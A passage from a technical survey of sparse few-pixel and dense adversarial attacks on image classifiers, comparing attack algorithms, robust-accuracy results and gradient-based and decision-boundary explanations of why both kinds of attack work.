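Croce and colleagues tested the attack on 500 ImageNet images with $k=50$, about 0.1% of the pixels. After at most 10,000 queries per image, ordinary VGG and ResNet-50 networks misclassified 98.2% and 95.8% of the images, respectively. These figures include images the networks misclassified before the attack. PGD₀, which has full access to the gradients, reached 87.0% and 81.2%. A white-box version of the saliency-map attack reached 42.6% and 39.6%, slightly less than a version that estimated the gradients from queries. CornerSearch is impractical at this resolution because trying eight colours at every position takes about 400,000 queries before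 the main search begins.

By changing 150 pixels per image, Sparse-RS fooled the VGG network on every image the network had classified correctly. It needed a median of 25 queries, each testing a semi-random pattern of bright and dark pixels.

### Making a count of pixels smooth

Random search ignores the gradient even where it is helpful. Sparse-PGD, the white-box attack by Zhong and Liu, makes gradients usable by splitting the change into two parts:

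$$\delta = p \odot m$$

Here $p$ holds a proposed change for every pixel, $m$ is a mask with a 1 for each selected pixel and a 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The brightness limits restrict each entry of $p$ to its own range, so the attack can update $p$ with the signs of the gradient, as in ordinary PGD. The mask has no useful gradient because its entries can only be 0 or 1. The attack therefore gives every pixel a continuous score, adjusts the scores by gradient ascent, and selects the $k$ pixels with the highest scores.

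A small change in the scores usually doesn't change which pixels the mask selects, so the search can stall. If the mask stays the same for three steps in a row without success, the attack assigns new random scores.

The attack also has two ways of updating the proposed colours. The "projected" variant updates only the selected pixels, which refines the current set. The "unprojected" variant updates every pixel's proposed colour, which explores more widely. Neither variant is stronger on every network, so Zhong and Liu combined both with Sparse-RS in sparse-AutoAttack, which gives each attack 10,000 iterations and counts an image as broken if any of the three succeeds. It has become the standard test for pixel budgets, much as AutoAttack is for attacks that can change every pixel. With a budget of 20 pixels, it lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 test set from 93.9%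 to 0.0%.

σ-zero takes another approach and looks for the smallest number of changes that causes an error. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, replaced the count with a smooth formula:

$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001$$

A change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to this sum, close to the 1 it would add to a true count. A change of 0.01 adds only 0.09, and a change of 0 adds 0. Unlike a true count, the formula has a gradient that the attack can use to find which changes are easy to shrink.

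The attack minimises this sum, divided by the number of values in the image, together with a loss that is zero once the network misclassifies the image. After each gradient step, it cancels every change smaller than a threshold, which starts at 0.3. If the current image fools the network, the attack raises the threshold to get a sparser solution. Otherwise, it lowers the threshold. It returns the sparsest successful image it found. The threshold is needed because the smooth formula allows many tiny changes. Without it, the attack altered nearly all of the 3,072 values in CIFAR-10 images.

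Cinà and colleagues count changes to individual colour values instead of pixels. Measured this way, σ-zero had a higher success rate than Sparse-RS, Sparse-PGD and PGD₀ in 17 of 18 comparisons. With up to 100 changed values, it fooled an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-18 on 99.7% of images, compared with 95.4% for the projected Sparse-PGD and 89.3% for Sparse-RS. Images that were already misclassified appear to count as successes in these figures.

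The ranking reverses on CIFAR-10 when testers count changed pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that, on nine networks that resist dense attacks, σ-zero left 19% to 37% of images unbroken at 20 pixels, far more than sparse-AutoAttack did. One reason is that σ-zero gains nothing from changing all three colours of a pixel, although a pixel budget counts this as one change. It also aims for a minimal change rather than success within a fixed budget. The tests also differed in that Cinà and colleagues allowed Sparse-RS only 2,000 queries, while the later test allowed 10,000.

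### Proposing with the gradient and accepting with the loss

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* treats every sparse attack as a way of proposing moves plus a rule for accepting them. Sparse-PGD uses the gradient to propose moves but accepts all of them, even those that make the attack worse. Sparse-RS accepts only moves that improve the attack but proposes them without using the gradient. The paper's own attack, the newest of these, combines Sparse-PGD's use of the gradient with Sparse-RS's acceptance rule.

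A simplified example in the paper shows how much the acceptance rule matters. An image has 1,024 pixels, of which 50 are "helpful", meaning that changing any one of them lowers the margin by the same amount. The attacker may change 20 pixels and needs at least 10 of them to be helpful, but the gradient doesn't indicate which pixels are.

If the attacker accepts every step, each set of 20 is no better than a fresh random draw. Such a draw contains one helpful pixel on average, and the chance of getting 10 or more is at most

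$$\binom{20}{10}\left(\frac{50}{1024}\right)^{10} \approx 1.4\times10^{-8}$$

which is one success in about 70 million steps. An attacker who accepts only improvements can collect helpful pixels one by one. With $j$ of them already in the set, a random swap helps if it removes one of the $20-j$ useless pixels and adds one of the $50-j$ helpful pixels still outside. The probability of this is

$$\frac{20-j}{20}\cdot\frac{50-j}{1004}$$

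Finding the first helpful pixel takes about 20 steps, finding the tenth takes about 45, and finding all ten takes about 300 in total. These counts are for a simplified case in which every pixel is either helpful or useless. Real pixels are more varied, but in the paper, the effect of swapping one pixel for another was nearly always the sum of the effects of adding one and removing the other.

Gradient-guided Random Search, the attack built on this idea, works as follows:

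1. Start from $k$ random pixels with random colours, and compute the margin and the gradient.
2. Score each unchanged pixel by the drop in the margin that the gradient predicts for its best extreme colour.
3. Score each changed pixel by how much it appears to contribute at present.
4. Draw pixels to add, loosely favouring high scores, and pixels to remove, more strongly favouring low contributions.
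5. Give each new pixel the extreme colour indicated by the signs of its gradient.
6. Run the network on the new image, and keep the swap only if the true margin has fallen.
7. After a failed swap, exclude the pixels involved until the attack accepts another one, so that it doesn't keep trying the same few.

For example, a pixel might have red, green and blue values of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, with a margin gradient of −1.0, 0.5 and 0.3. The colour predicted to lower the margin most is pure red. Raising red to 1 should lower the margin by 0.80, and lowering green and blue to 0 should lower it by a further 0.30 and 0.27, for a score of 1.37.

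Each pixel is drawn with probability proportional to $e^{z/T}$, where $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeds the average. The temperature $T$ is 4 for additions, so a pixel two standard deviations above average is only about 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. For removals, $T$ is 1 and the ratio is about 7.4. These settings were chosen after measurements of how reliable each gradient score is.

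Tests of the real attack confirm that acceptance matters. When the attack accepted every proposal, an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 kept 27.3% robust accuracy at $k=50$, compared with 3.3% under the normal attack. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a budget of five pixels, the figures were 17.5% and 6.0%.

The table compares robust accuracy under the main attacks, each with 10,000 iterations or queries. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The Sparse-PGD column gives the better of its two variants. XCiT is a design based on transformers instead of standard convolutional layers.

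| Network and training | $k$ | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | sparse-AutoAttack | σ-zero | Gradient-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, ordinary | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 26.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, ordinary | 10 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 WideResNet, against L-infinity changes | 20 | 8.7% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 18.8% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, against L2 changes | 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 26.9% | 6.4% |
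| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, against Sparse-PGD | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 85.8% | 58.0% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, ordinary | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 5.7% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet XCiT, against L-infinity changes | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 37.2% | 26.4% |

Ordinary networks have almost no resistance once the attacker can change more than a few pixels. The CIFAR-10 network in the first two rows kept 20.6% robust accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack with three pixels, 5.7% with five and 0.1% with ten. The one-pixel attack succeeds only roughly a third of the time on similar networks, so it makes them look more resistant to sparse changes than they are.

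The fifth row shows the risk of relying on one attack. A developer who tested that network only with Sparse-PGD, the attack used in its training, would have measured a robust accuracy of 80.5%. Random search, which uses no gradients, lowered it to 61.4%.

Gradient-guided Random Search was stronger than sparse-AutoAttack or within one percentage point of it in 17 of 18 combinations of network and budget, and significantly stronger in eight. It was clearly weaker on the network trained against L2 changes. On CIFAR-10 it took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 images, compared with 527 to 699 seconds for a full run of all three attacks in sparse-AutoAttack. It needs gradients, so it cannot replace Sparse-RS when the attacker sees only the network's outputs.

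Even these results overstate robustness. In tests of XCiT on 1,000 images, Gradient-guided Random Search broke 50 that sparse-AutoAttack missed, and sparse-AutoAttack broke 30 that Gradient-guided Random Search missed. Counting an image as broken if either attack succeeds lowers XCiT's robust accuracy to 23.4%.

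## Adding up pixel sensitivities as a common explanation

If the first-order approximation held over an attack's entire change, an attacker could get the same total drop in the margin from thousands of tiny terms or a few large ones. The gradient alone would then explain both kinds of attack. This is the simplest common explanation available, and it makes numerical predictions.

### The linear argument

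Goodfellow and colleagues began with a classifier that only computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Ordinary image files store brightness in 256 levels, so a classifier should ignore any change smaller than one level. But a weighted sum can't ignore such changes. If each of the $n$ inputs moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have an average size of $m$, the sum changes by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with $n$.

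With 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the sum changes by 0.96. If the signs of the changes were random, most of the terms would cancel and the typical change would be about 0.017, or 55 times smaller. This explains why random noise does much less damage than an attack of the same size.

The fast gradient sign method is exact for a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at a budget of 0.25. They argued that deep networks share the weakness because developers choose components such as ReLU to behave almost linearly, which makes training easier. When they moved an image along the sign direction, a deep network's logits followed nearly straight segments. They also gave a linear classifier the images that had fooled the deep network. When both models were wrong, they chose the same class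 84.6% of the time.

The argument so far concerns dense changes. In the example with weights of 0.01, changing all three colour values of one pixel by 0.5 moves the sum by only 0.015, so a one-pixel attack would almost never work. The additive account can explain few-pixel attacks only if some pixels matter far more than others.

### The best change under each limit

L1, L2 and L-infinity are all cases of the $L_p$ size of a change, $(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$. Setting $p=1$ gives L1, setting $p=2$ gives L2, and letting $p$ go to infinity gives L-infinity.

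Suppose the attacker can make any change of $L_p$ size up to $\epsilon$ and trusts the first-order approximation. Each value should move against the sign of its gradient, and the only open question is how far. Moving value $i$ slightly further gains an amount proportional to $|g_i|$ and uses up budget in proportion to $|\delta_i|^{p-1}$. At the best split, gain per unit of budget is equal for all values, since otherwise the attacker could shift some budget and do better. So

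$$|\delta_i| \propto |g_i|^{1/(p-1)} = |g_i|^{q-1}, \qquad \text{where } \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

Scaling this to use the whole budget gives the formula that Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived for attacks that raise the loss. For the margin it reads:

$$\delta_i = -\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\lVert g\rVert_q}\right)^{q-1}$$

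Multiplying each change by its gradient and adding up the results gives a predicted drop of $\epsilon\lVert g\rVert_q$, the attack's budget times the $L_q$ size of the gradient. This $L_q$ size is called the dual norm of the attacker's $L_p$ limit. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) bases its theory on this first-order estimate of an attack's damage. The dual norm is the sum of all the gradient sizes under an L-infinity limit and the single largest one under an L1 limit.

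The five-value input used earlier to illustrate the attacks has gradient sizes of 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, 1.5 and 0.6. The table gives the best change to each value as a fraction of the largest change, ignoring brightness limits.

| Limit | Exponent $q-1$ | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 | Value 5 | Value 4's share of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p=\infty$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 43% |
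| $p=4$ | 1/3 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.74 | 50% |
| $p=2$ | 1 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.40 | 63% |
| $p=1.5$ | 2 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.004 | 1 | 0.16 | 77% |
| $p=1$ | infinite | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

One formula therefore runs from a change to every pixel to a change to a single value, using the same gradient throughout. (If several values tie for the steepest gradient at $p=1$, the attacker can divide the budget among them in any way, as *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) notes.)

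A pixel budget lies outside this family because L0 counts changes and ignores their size. The linear problem is still easy to solve. At its best extreme colour, pixel $i$ contributes

$$\Phi_i = \sum_c |g_{ic}|\,r_{ic},$$

where $r_{ic}$ is the room that colour $c$ has to move in the harmful direction before it reaches 0 or 1. The best $k$-pixel attack takes the $k$ largest of these scores, and the predicted drop is their sum. If the additive account were exact, an attacker would only have to sort a list.

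If the five values are greyscale pixels, their scores are 0.45, 0.32, 0.08, 0.975 and 0.36. The dense change of 0.1 to all five lowered the predicted margin by 0.35, so a full change to the first, fourth or fifth pixel alone would lower it by more than that.

### One weakness without the other

For a linear classifier, the size of the smallest change that causes an error equals the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights. Resistance to dense L∞ changes therefore depends on the sum of the weights' absolute values, and resistance to L1 changes depends on the largest absolute value. Concentrating the weights on a few inputs can reduce the sum but may increase the largest value.

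*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) provides evidence for the first half of this explanation. Classifiers built on a representation with mostly zero weights kept high accuracy under L-infinity attacks that caused the ordinary version's accuracy to collapse. The advantage was smaller under L2 attacks, as expected from the dual norms.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that some tasks force a trade-off between resisting L1 changes and resisting small dense changes. In their task, the label is +1 or −1. One strong input usually equals the label, and each of $d$ weak inputs is mostly noise, shifted towards the label by $\alpha/\sqrt d$, where $\alpha$ is a constant. A classifier that uses only the strong input is unaffected by small dense changes, but an L1 change of size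 2 to that input reverses its answer. A classifier that adds up the weak inputs withstands this L1 change, but shifting each weak input by $2\alpha/\sqrt d$ away from the label fools it. They proved that no classifier for this task, linear or not, can have an average error rate below one half over the two attacks.

The additive account explains how a network can have both weaknesses, but does not imply that every network does. A network has both only if its gradient is large in total and uneven enough for a few pixels to dominate. The account does not explain why ordinary training produces such gradients, so that needs a separate explanation.

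### How the effect grows with image size

Goodfellow and colleagues' formula $\epsilon m n$ suggests that vulnerability grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this because the average weight $m$ shrinks as the number of inputs grows. Developers usually start training with random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs to a unit, which stops signals from exploding or fading as they pass through the layers. With $d$ inputs, a typical weight is therefore about $1/\sqrt d$ in size, and the total effect is

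$$\epsilon \cdot d\cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt d} = \epsilon\sqrt d.$$

Doubling an image's width and height quadruples $d$ and doubles the damage that a dense attack can do at the same $\epsilon$.

This derivation covers a single unit. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the same growth at the start of training for deep ReLU networks with fully connected or convolutional layers. Adding layers or connections creates more paths from a pixel to the output, but the standard starting weights shrink by just enough to compensate, so the result hardly depends on the architecture. The proof assumes that each ReLU blocks half of its inputs independently of the weights, and it does not cover networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

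Because training changes the weights, they also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, which added no information, and trained similar networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Accuracy on unmodified images did not depend on size, but the sum of the gradient sizes still grew with $\sqrt d$, and so did vulnerability. Adversarial training weakened this dependence and removed it at about the strength where accuracy began to fall.

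Photographs that gain real detail at higher resolution follow the same trend more slowly. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compared images of 64 and 400 pixels per side. At the larger size, the mean squared change needed to cause an error was about 15-fold lower on one dataset and 5.6-fold lower on another, so the typical change per pixel fell 3.9-fold and 2.4-fold. The square-root rule would predict a 6.25-fold fall if margins stayed the same.

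The rule also implies that few-pixel attacks must change more pixels in a larger image to do the same damage. If each pixel's gradient shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$, the number needed grows as $\sqrt d$. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 picture, so an attacker should need to change about seven times as many. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, changing five pixels cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 5.7%. On an ordinary ImageNet network, changing 20 pixels left 17.6% and changing 50 left 2.6%, so reaching 5.7% should take between 20 and 50 pixels. This is consistent with the predicted 35, but the two networks differ in design, accuracy and number of classes, so the agreement may be luck.

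### Attacks between the extremes

If one formula covers the whole range of limits, attacks should become steadily more concentrated as $p$ falls towards 1. Duhme and colleagues tested values of $p$ between 1 and 2 on nine convolutional and transformer networks and four datasets, tuning the budgets so that the attacks did equal damage. They measured each change's sparsity (how unevenly its size was spread over the image) and smoothness (how little it varied between neighbouring pixels).

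Sparsity generally rose as $p$ fell from 2, as the formula predicts, but it peaked near $p=1.3$ rather than at 1. Smoothness levelled off at about $p=1.4$. The best compromise between sparsity and smoothness was around $p=1.3$ for convolutional networks and mostly 1.4 to 1.5 for transformers.

The peak doesn't refute the formula, which describes the best change for one fixed gradient. Real attacks take many steps with different gradients, and brightness limits force an attack near $p=1$ to change more values once those with the largest gradients reach their limits. Duhme and colleagues had to use a different attack algorithm at exactly $p=1$, which they name as the main reason for the peak. Their range of $p$ excludes L-infinity attacks and strict pixel budgets.

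The capped L1 attacks of Shirian and colleagues also test the additive account. Under that account, an attacker with L1 total $B$ and a cap of $c$ per value should change the $B/c$ steepest values by $c$ each, for a predicted drop of $B$ times their average gradient. On CIFAR-10, where $B$ was 4, the attacker should change 4 values without a cap and about 32 under a cap of 32/255. Attacks kept nearly all their success under such caps. This would follow if the 32 steepest values were almost as steep as the top 4, or if the budget was larger than most images required, which is plausible given success rates of 89% to 97% without a cap.

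Clipping a finished attack to the cap worked much worse, by up to 88 percentage points, than spreading the budget under the cap from the start. This fits the idea that the total budget matters more than how the attacker spreads it.

### How many pixels one brightness step is worth

The additive account can supply an exchange rate between the two budgets. As an illustration, suppose that every gradient entry has the same size $\bar g$, and let $s$ be the average room that a value has to move in the harmful direction. A dense change to an image of $N$ colour pixels lowers the margin by $3N\epsilon\bar g$, and a full change to $k$ pixels lowers it by $3ks\bar g$. The two are equal when

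$$k = \frac{N\epsilon}{s}.$$

A value at brightness $x$ can fall by $x$ or rise by $1-x$. If each direction is equally likely to be the harmful one, the largest possible harmful change averages 0.5. With a flat gradient, two attacks do equal damage when their L1 sizes are equal. For a CIFAR-10 picture with $N=1{,}024$ pixels, changing every pixel by 1/255 therefore does as much damage as changing 8 pixels as far as possible, and a dense budget of 8/255 matches 64 pixels.

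Uneven gradients lower these numbers, because the few-pixel attacker can pick the steepest pixels while the dense attacker has to use them all. Suppose instead that the image is grey and its 1,024 gradient entries are random draws from a bell curve centred on zero. Then about 2 pixels match a dense attack of size 1/255, and about 19 match one of size 8/255.

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, measure unevenness by the participation ratio:

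$$\text{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\lVert g\rVert_1}{\lVert g\rVert_2}\right)^2$$

$\text{PR}_1$ is the effective number of values that contribute to the gradient. It ranges from 1, when only one value contributes, to $d$, when all contribute equally, and is 3.4 for the five-value input. The cosine of the angle between the best L2 change and the best L-infinity change is $\sqrt{\text{PR}_1/d}$. For gradients whose values follow a bell curve, $\text{PR}_1$ is about 64% of $d$, so even a gradient that looks well spread by this measure reduces the change a few-pixel attack needs by a factor of several.

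Training can change the ratio. Mehouachi and Jabari found that it dropped sharply during one-step adversarial training, at the moment the network lost its resistance to many-step attacks. The exchange rate therefore depends on the network.

Fooling real networks takes far fewer pixels than the flat rate suggests. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that one CIFAR-10 network trained to resist dense changes had a robust accuracy of 44.3% against five-pixel attacks, 23.6% against ten pixels and 0.7% against 30. The defended networks surveyed in *VanillaBench* averaged 53% against dense changes of 8/255, or eight brightness steps. By this rough comparison, changing five pixels does more damage than changing every pixel by eight steps. Matching that dense change would take 64 pixels under the flat rate and 19 under the bell curve. Either the gradients are very uneven, or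 full pixel changes have effects that the gradient doesn't predict.

### Testing the forecast

The first-order forecast works well for tiny dense changes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks by several methods and attacked them with changes of up to 0.5% of the brightness range, or 1.3 steps. The average gradient size almost determined how vulnerable a network was, whatever the training method. The gradient's L1 and L2 sizes also rose and fell together, so they suggested that protection against one kind of attack carries over to others. But they did not include the largest gradient entry in this comparison, and that entry matters most for a sparse attack.

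*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested the forecast for whole pixels. On 12 CIFAR-10 and 5 ImageNet networks, a few-pixel attack ran for up to 1,000 steps and then paused on 64 images where it had not yet succeeded. For each pixel the attack had not changed, the experimenters predicted the effect of switching it to its best extreme colour, then ran the network to measure the true effect.

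A correlation of 1 would mean that the forecasts were right up to a constant scale and offset, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they were no help. The ranking column compares only the order of the pixels. The last column gives the share of cases in which the colour indicated by the gradient's signs was the best of the eight extreme colours, where guessing would give 12.5%.

| Networks | Correlation, size of effect | Correlation, ranking of pixels | Best colour indicated |
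|---|---|---|---|
| Nine CIFAR-10, trained against dense changes | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.28 | 26% to 36% |
| One CIFAR-10, ordinary | −0.09 | 0.00 | 23% |
| Two CIFAR-10, trained against sparse changes | −0.29 and −0.13 | −0.24 and −0.17 | 13% and 11% |
| Four ImageNet, trained against dense changes | −0.05 to 0.04 | 0.06 to 0.12 | 15% to 23% |
| One ImageNet, ordinary | −0.21 | −0.17 | 21% |

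Even with a correlation of 0.28, the forecast accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the true effects. The forecasts were slightly worse than no forecast on the ordinary networks, where few-pixel attacks succeed most easily.

The errors were large for the pixels that the additive account relies on. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, the predicted drop in the margin averaged 0.461 for the top-scoring 0.1% of pixels, but the true drop was 0.072. On a defended ImageNet network, the predicted drop for the top pixels was 0.074, but changing them raised the margin by 0.020. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* concludes that on defended ImageNet networks, the pixels with the largest gradients are also the most non-linear.

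The test may be somewhat harsh, because by the time the search paused, it had probably used many of the pixels for which the gradient was right, and the sample excluded the images it had already broken. The forecast could be more accurate at the original image. But a few-pixel attack has to work from states like these, including on images for which sorting by gradient is not enough.

The same curvature distorts the prediction for an all-pixel attack much less. The error shrinks with the square of the pixel change, while the predicted effect shrinks in proportion to it, so the relative error for a shift of 8/255 is about 32 times smaller than for a full-range change.

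The gradient still carried some information about whole pixels. On the nine defended CIFAR-10 networks, the attack accepted a new pixel 1.3 to 3 times as often when the pixel's colour came from the gradient's signs as when it was random. On ImageNet the advantage was 6% to 22%. On the two networks trained against sparse changes, random colours did better. The gradient was more informative about pixels that the attack had already changed. On the four defended ImageNet networks, its estimates of their contributions had a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 with the actual contributions.

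### Additivity without accurate sizes

The effects of different pixels did add up, even though the gradient got their sizes wrong. For swaps of one pixel for another, the sum of the two separate effects had a correlation of 0.95 to 1.00 with the true effect. The two findings are compatible if the margin behaves roughly like

$$m(x+\delta) \approx m(x) + \sum_i h_i(\delta_i),$$

where $h_i$ is a separate curve for each pixel. The gradient gives the slope of each curve at the start, which may be a poor guide to where the curve ends up.

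Suppose brightening pixel A has no effect until its value has risen by 0.3, and then lowers the margin at a rate of 2. A ReLU that starts switched off can produce this effect. Brightening pixel B lowers the margin at a rate of 1 from the start, but has no further effect after a rise of 0.1.

| Change | Predicted drop | True drop |
|---|---|---|
| A by 0.8 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B by 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Both by 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
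| Both by 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The true effects add exactly in every row, but the gradient ranks the two pixels in the wrong order for a large change. A dense attacker gains only from changing B, while a one-pixel attacker should change A. The two attacks therefore use different pixels, even though both work by adding up effects.

Tramèr and Boneh found indirect support for the idea that the effects of the two kinds of change add up. They tested attacks that combined a fraction of an L-infinity budget with the complementary fraction of an L1 budget on the same image. If effects add linearly, such a mixture lowers the margin by a weighted average of the two pure attacks' effects, so it can never beat the better of them. The CIFAR-10 networks they tested were as robust to mixtures as to an attacker who chose the better pure attack for each image. These networks had been trained to resist both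 kinds of change, and networks without that training may behave differently.

The swap measurements are also weaker evidence than a correlation near 1 suggests. They cover only one added and one removed pixel, and the sum of the two effects can track the result closely simply because one effect is much larger than the other. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, removing a pixel set the attack back by about 2.4 in margin on average, which was probably much larger than the effect of most additions. A dense change involves more than half a million pairs of pixels, and interactions too weak to notice in one pair could matter when added together.

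If the separate curves are a fair description, they explain why a measure of sensitivity near the image can predict dense attacks well and sparse ones badly. They also explain why the two attacks agree only partly on which images are vulnerable, since a pixel whose curve starts with a shallow slope can still have a large effect when it is changed a lot. Converting one attack's budget into the other's would require measuring each pixel's whole curve.

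They also imply that flattening the gradient around each image may not protect against a large change to one pixel. For example, *DeepDefense* (2025) reports that its defence, which penalises certain gradients during training, made networks more resistant to gradient-based attacks, but that all the networks it compared were about equally vulnerable to the one-pixel attack.

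## The shape of decision regions as a common explanation

A gradient describes the margin near one image. Several researchers have instead studied how close the decision boundary is to ordinary images, in which directions, and how sharply it bends. If the boundary is close to an image in enough directions, both a faint change to every pixel and a strong change to one pixel could push the image across it.

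### Nearly flat boundaries

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) asked how far an image is from the decision boundary when an attacker can move it only in some directions. They restricted the attacker to a random subspace, made up of all combinations of $m$ randomly chosen patterns, for an image with $d$ values. The attacker is unrestricted when $m=d$ and can only add or subtract a single random pattern when $m=1$.

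For a flat boundary, the shortest distance $r^*$ equals the margin divided by the length of the gradient. An attacker confined to a subspace can use only the part of the gradient that lies inside it. A random subspace captures about $m/d$ of the gradient's squared length, so the distance grows to

$$r_S \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;r^*.$$

An attacker limited to a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a change only ten times as long as the shortest one possible with all of them. With a single random direction on a 224 by 224 ImageNet picture, the change must be about 388 times as long. The approximation is close when $m$, the number of dimensions the attacker can use, is in the hundreds and much looser when $m$ is tiny.

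Real decision boundaries are curved, and Fawzi and colleagues measured the curvature at each point by the largest ball that touches the boundary there without crossing it. A smaller ball means a sharper bend. They proved that the square-root rule still roughly holds if every such ball is large enough compared with $r^*$. They then tested the rule on four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of the input dimensions, the measured distance averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted distance. Two-dimensional slices through the boundary looked almost straight, except at corners where the boundaries with different classes met.

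The subspace doesn't have to be random. In one demonstration, an attack that could only combine shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" still fooled the network with a message too faint to see.

The possible changes to a single colour pixel also form a subspace, with three dimensions. Suppose the boundary is 0.2 away from a CIFAR-10 image in Euclidean distance. If the pixel had no more influence than a random three-dimensional subspace, reaching the boundary would take a change of $0.2\times\sqrt{3072/3}$, or 6.4, but the largest possible change to a pixel, from black to white, is 1.73. Changing one pixel can therefore reach a flat boundary only if the gradient's component in that pixel is at least 0.2/1.73, or about 11.5%, of the gradient's full length. The root-mean-square average across pixels is 3.1%.

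A dense attack can cross the same boundary by shifting every value by a little over one brightness step, if the gradient's entries follow a bell curve. But under that assumption, only about one image in 150,000 would have a pixel holding 11.5% of the gradient's length, while one-pixel attacks on ordinary networks succeed on roughly a third of images. So either real gradients are far more concentrated than a bell curve would make them, or the boundary bends towards the image somewhere along the path traced by changing the pixel.

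*Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022) links the distance to the boundary in a given direction with the features in the training data, and finds that networks strongly tend to ignore directions that don't help to separate the classes. Influence could therefore be concentrated in a few directions.

Bending is also likely at this scale, since a black-to-white pixel change is almost nine times as long as the assumed distance to the boundary. The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues guarantees the square-root rule for a subspace as small as one pixel only if the balls have a radius of at least 1,024, but the cube of possible CIFAR-10 images is only 55 across from corner to corner. The rule could still hold when this condition fails. For one network, the curvature that Fawzi and colleagues estimated from flat slices did meet the condition at $m=d/1000$, about one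 pixel's share of a CIFAR-10 image. They note, however, that such slices don't capture the curvature in the theorem.

SparseFool, which finds sparse changes by treating the boundary as flat, provides a practical test. Modas and colleagues had expected one flat approximation per image to be enough. Often it wasn't, because the sparse change carried the image out of the neighbourhood in which the boundary was flat. On CIFAR-10 they got better results by aiming three times as far as the estimated boundary. On ImageNet they also varied how far each value could move, and beyond about 25 brightness steps the extra room hardly reduced the number of changed pixels. With a perfectly flat boundary it should have, since each influential value could then do more of the work. (SparseFool is a wasteful attack, so some of this may be its own fault.)

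Flat boundaries can explain both kinds of attack, but this explanation adds little to the additive account, because a boundary is flat wherever the first-order approximation is exact. It requires the same uneven gradients to explain one-pixel attacks, and it doesn't explain why the boundary is 0.2 away. The unevenness would also have to vary from image to image, because some images in Kotyan and Vargas's comparison were vulnerable to only one of the two attacks.

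### Why a handful of inputs might always be enough

Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, built a theory for L0 alone, which they call Hamming distance. They began with a toy classifier that divides the input space into cells with flat boundaries, or hyperplanes, and assigns each cell a label. Each hyperplane is the set of points where some weighted sum of the inputs, plus a constant, equals zero. A point's cell depends only on whether each of these expressions is positive or negative, so 20 hyperplanes can produce $2^{20}$ cells, a little over a million.

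To move from one cell to another, an attacker needs to change only enough inputs to push every expression at once towards the sign it has in the target cell. The attacker can then keep going in that direction until every expression has that sign, whatever its starting value.

Take three hyperplanes and a target cell with the signs plus, minus, minus:

| Expression | Raise input A by 1 | Raise input B by 1 | Raise A by 1 and B by 0.75 |
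|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +1 | +2.75 |
| 2 | +1 | −2 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | −0.25 |

Neither input has the right pattern of signs alone, whether the attacker raises it or lowers it. The mixture does.

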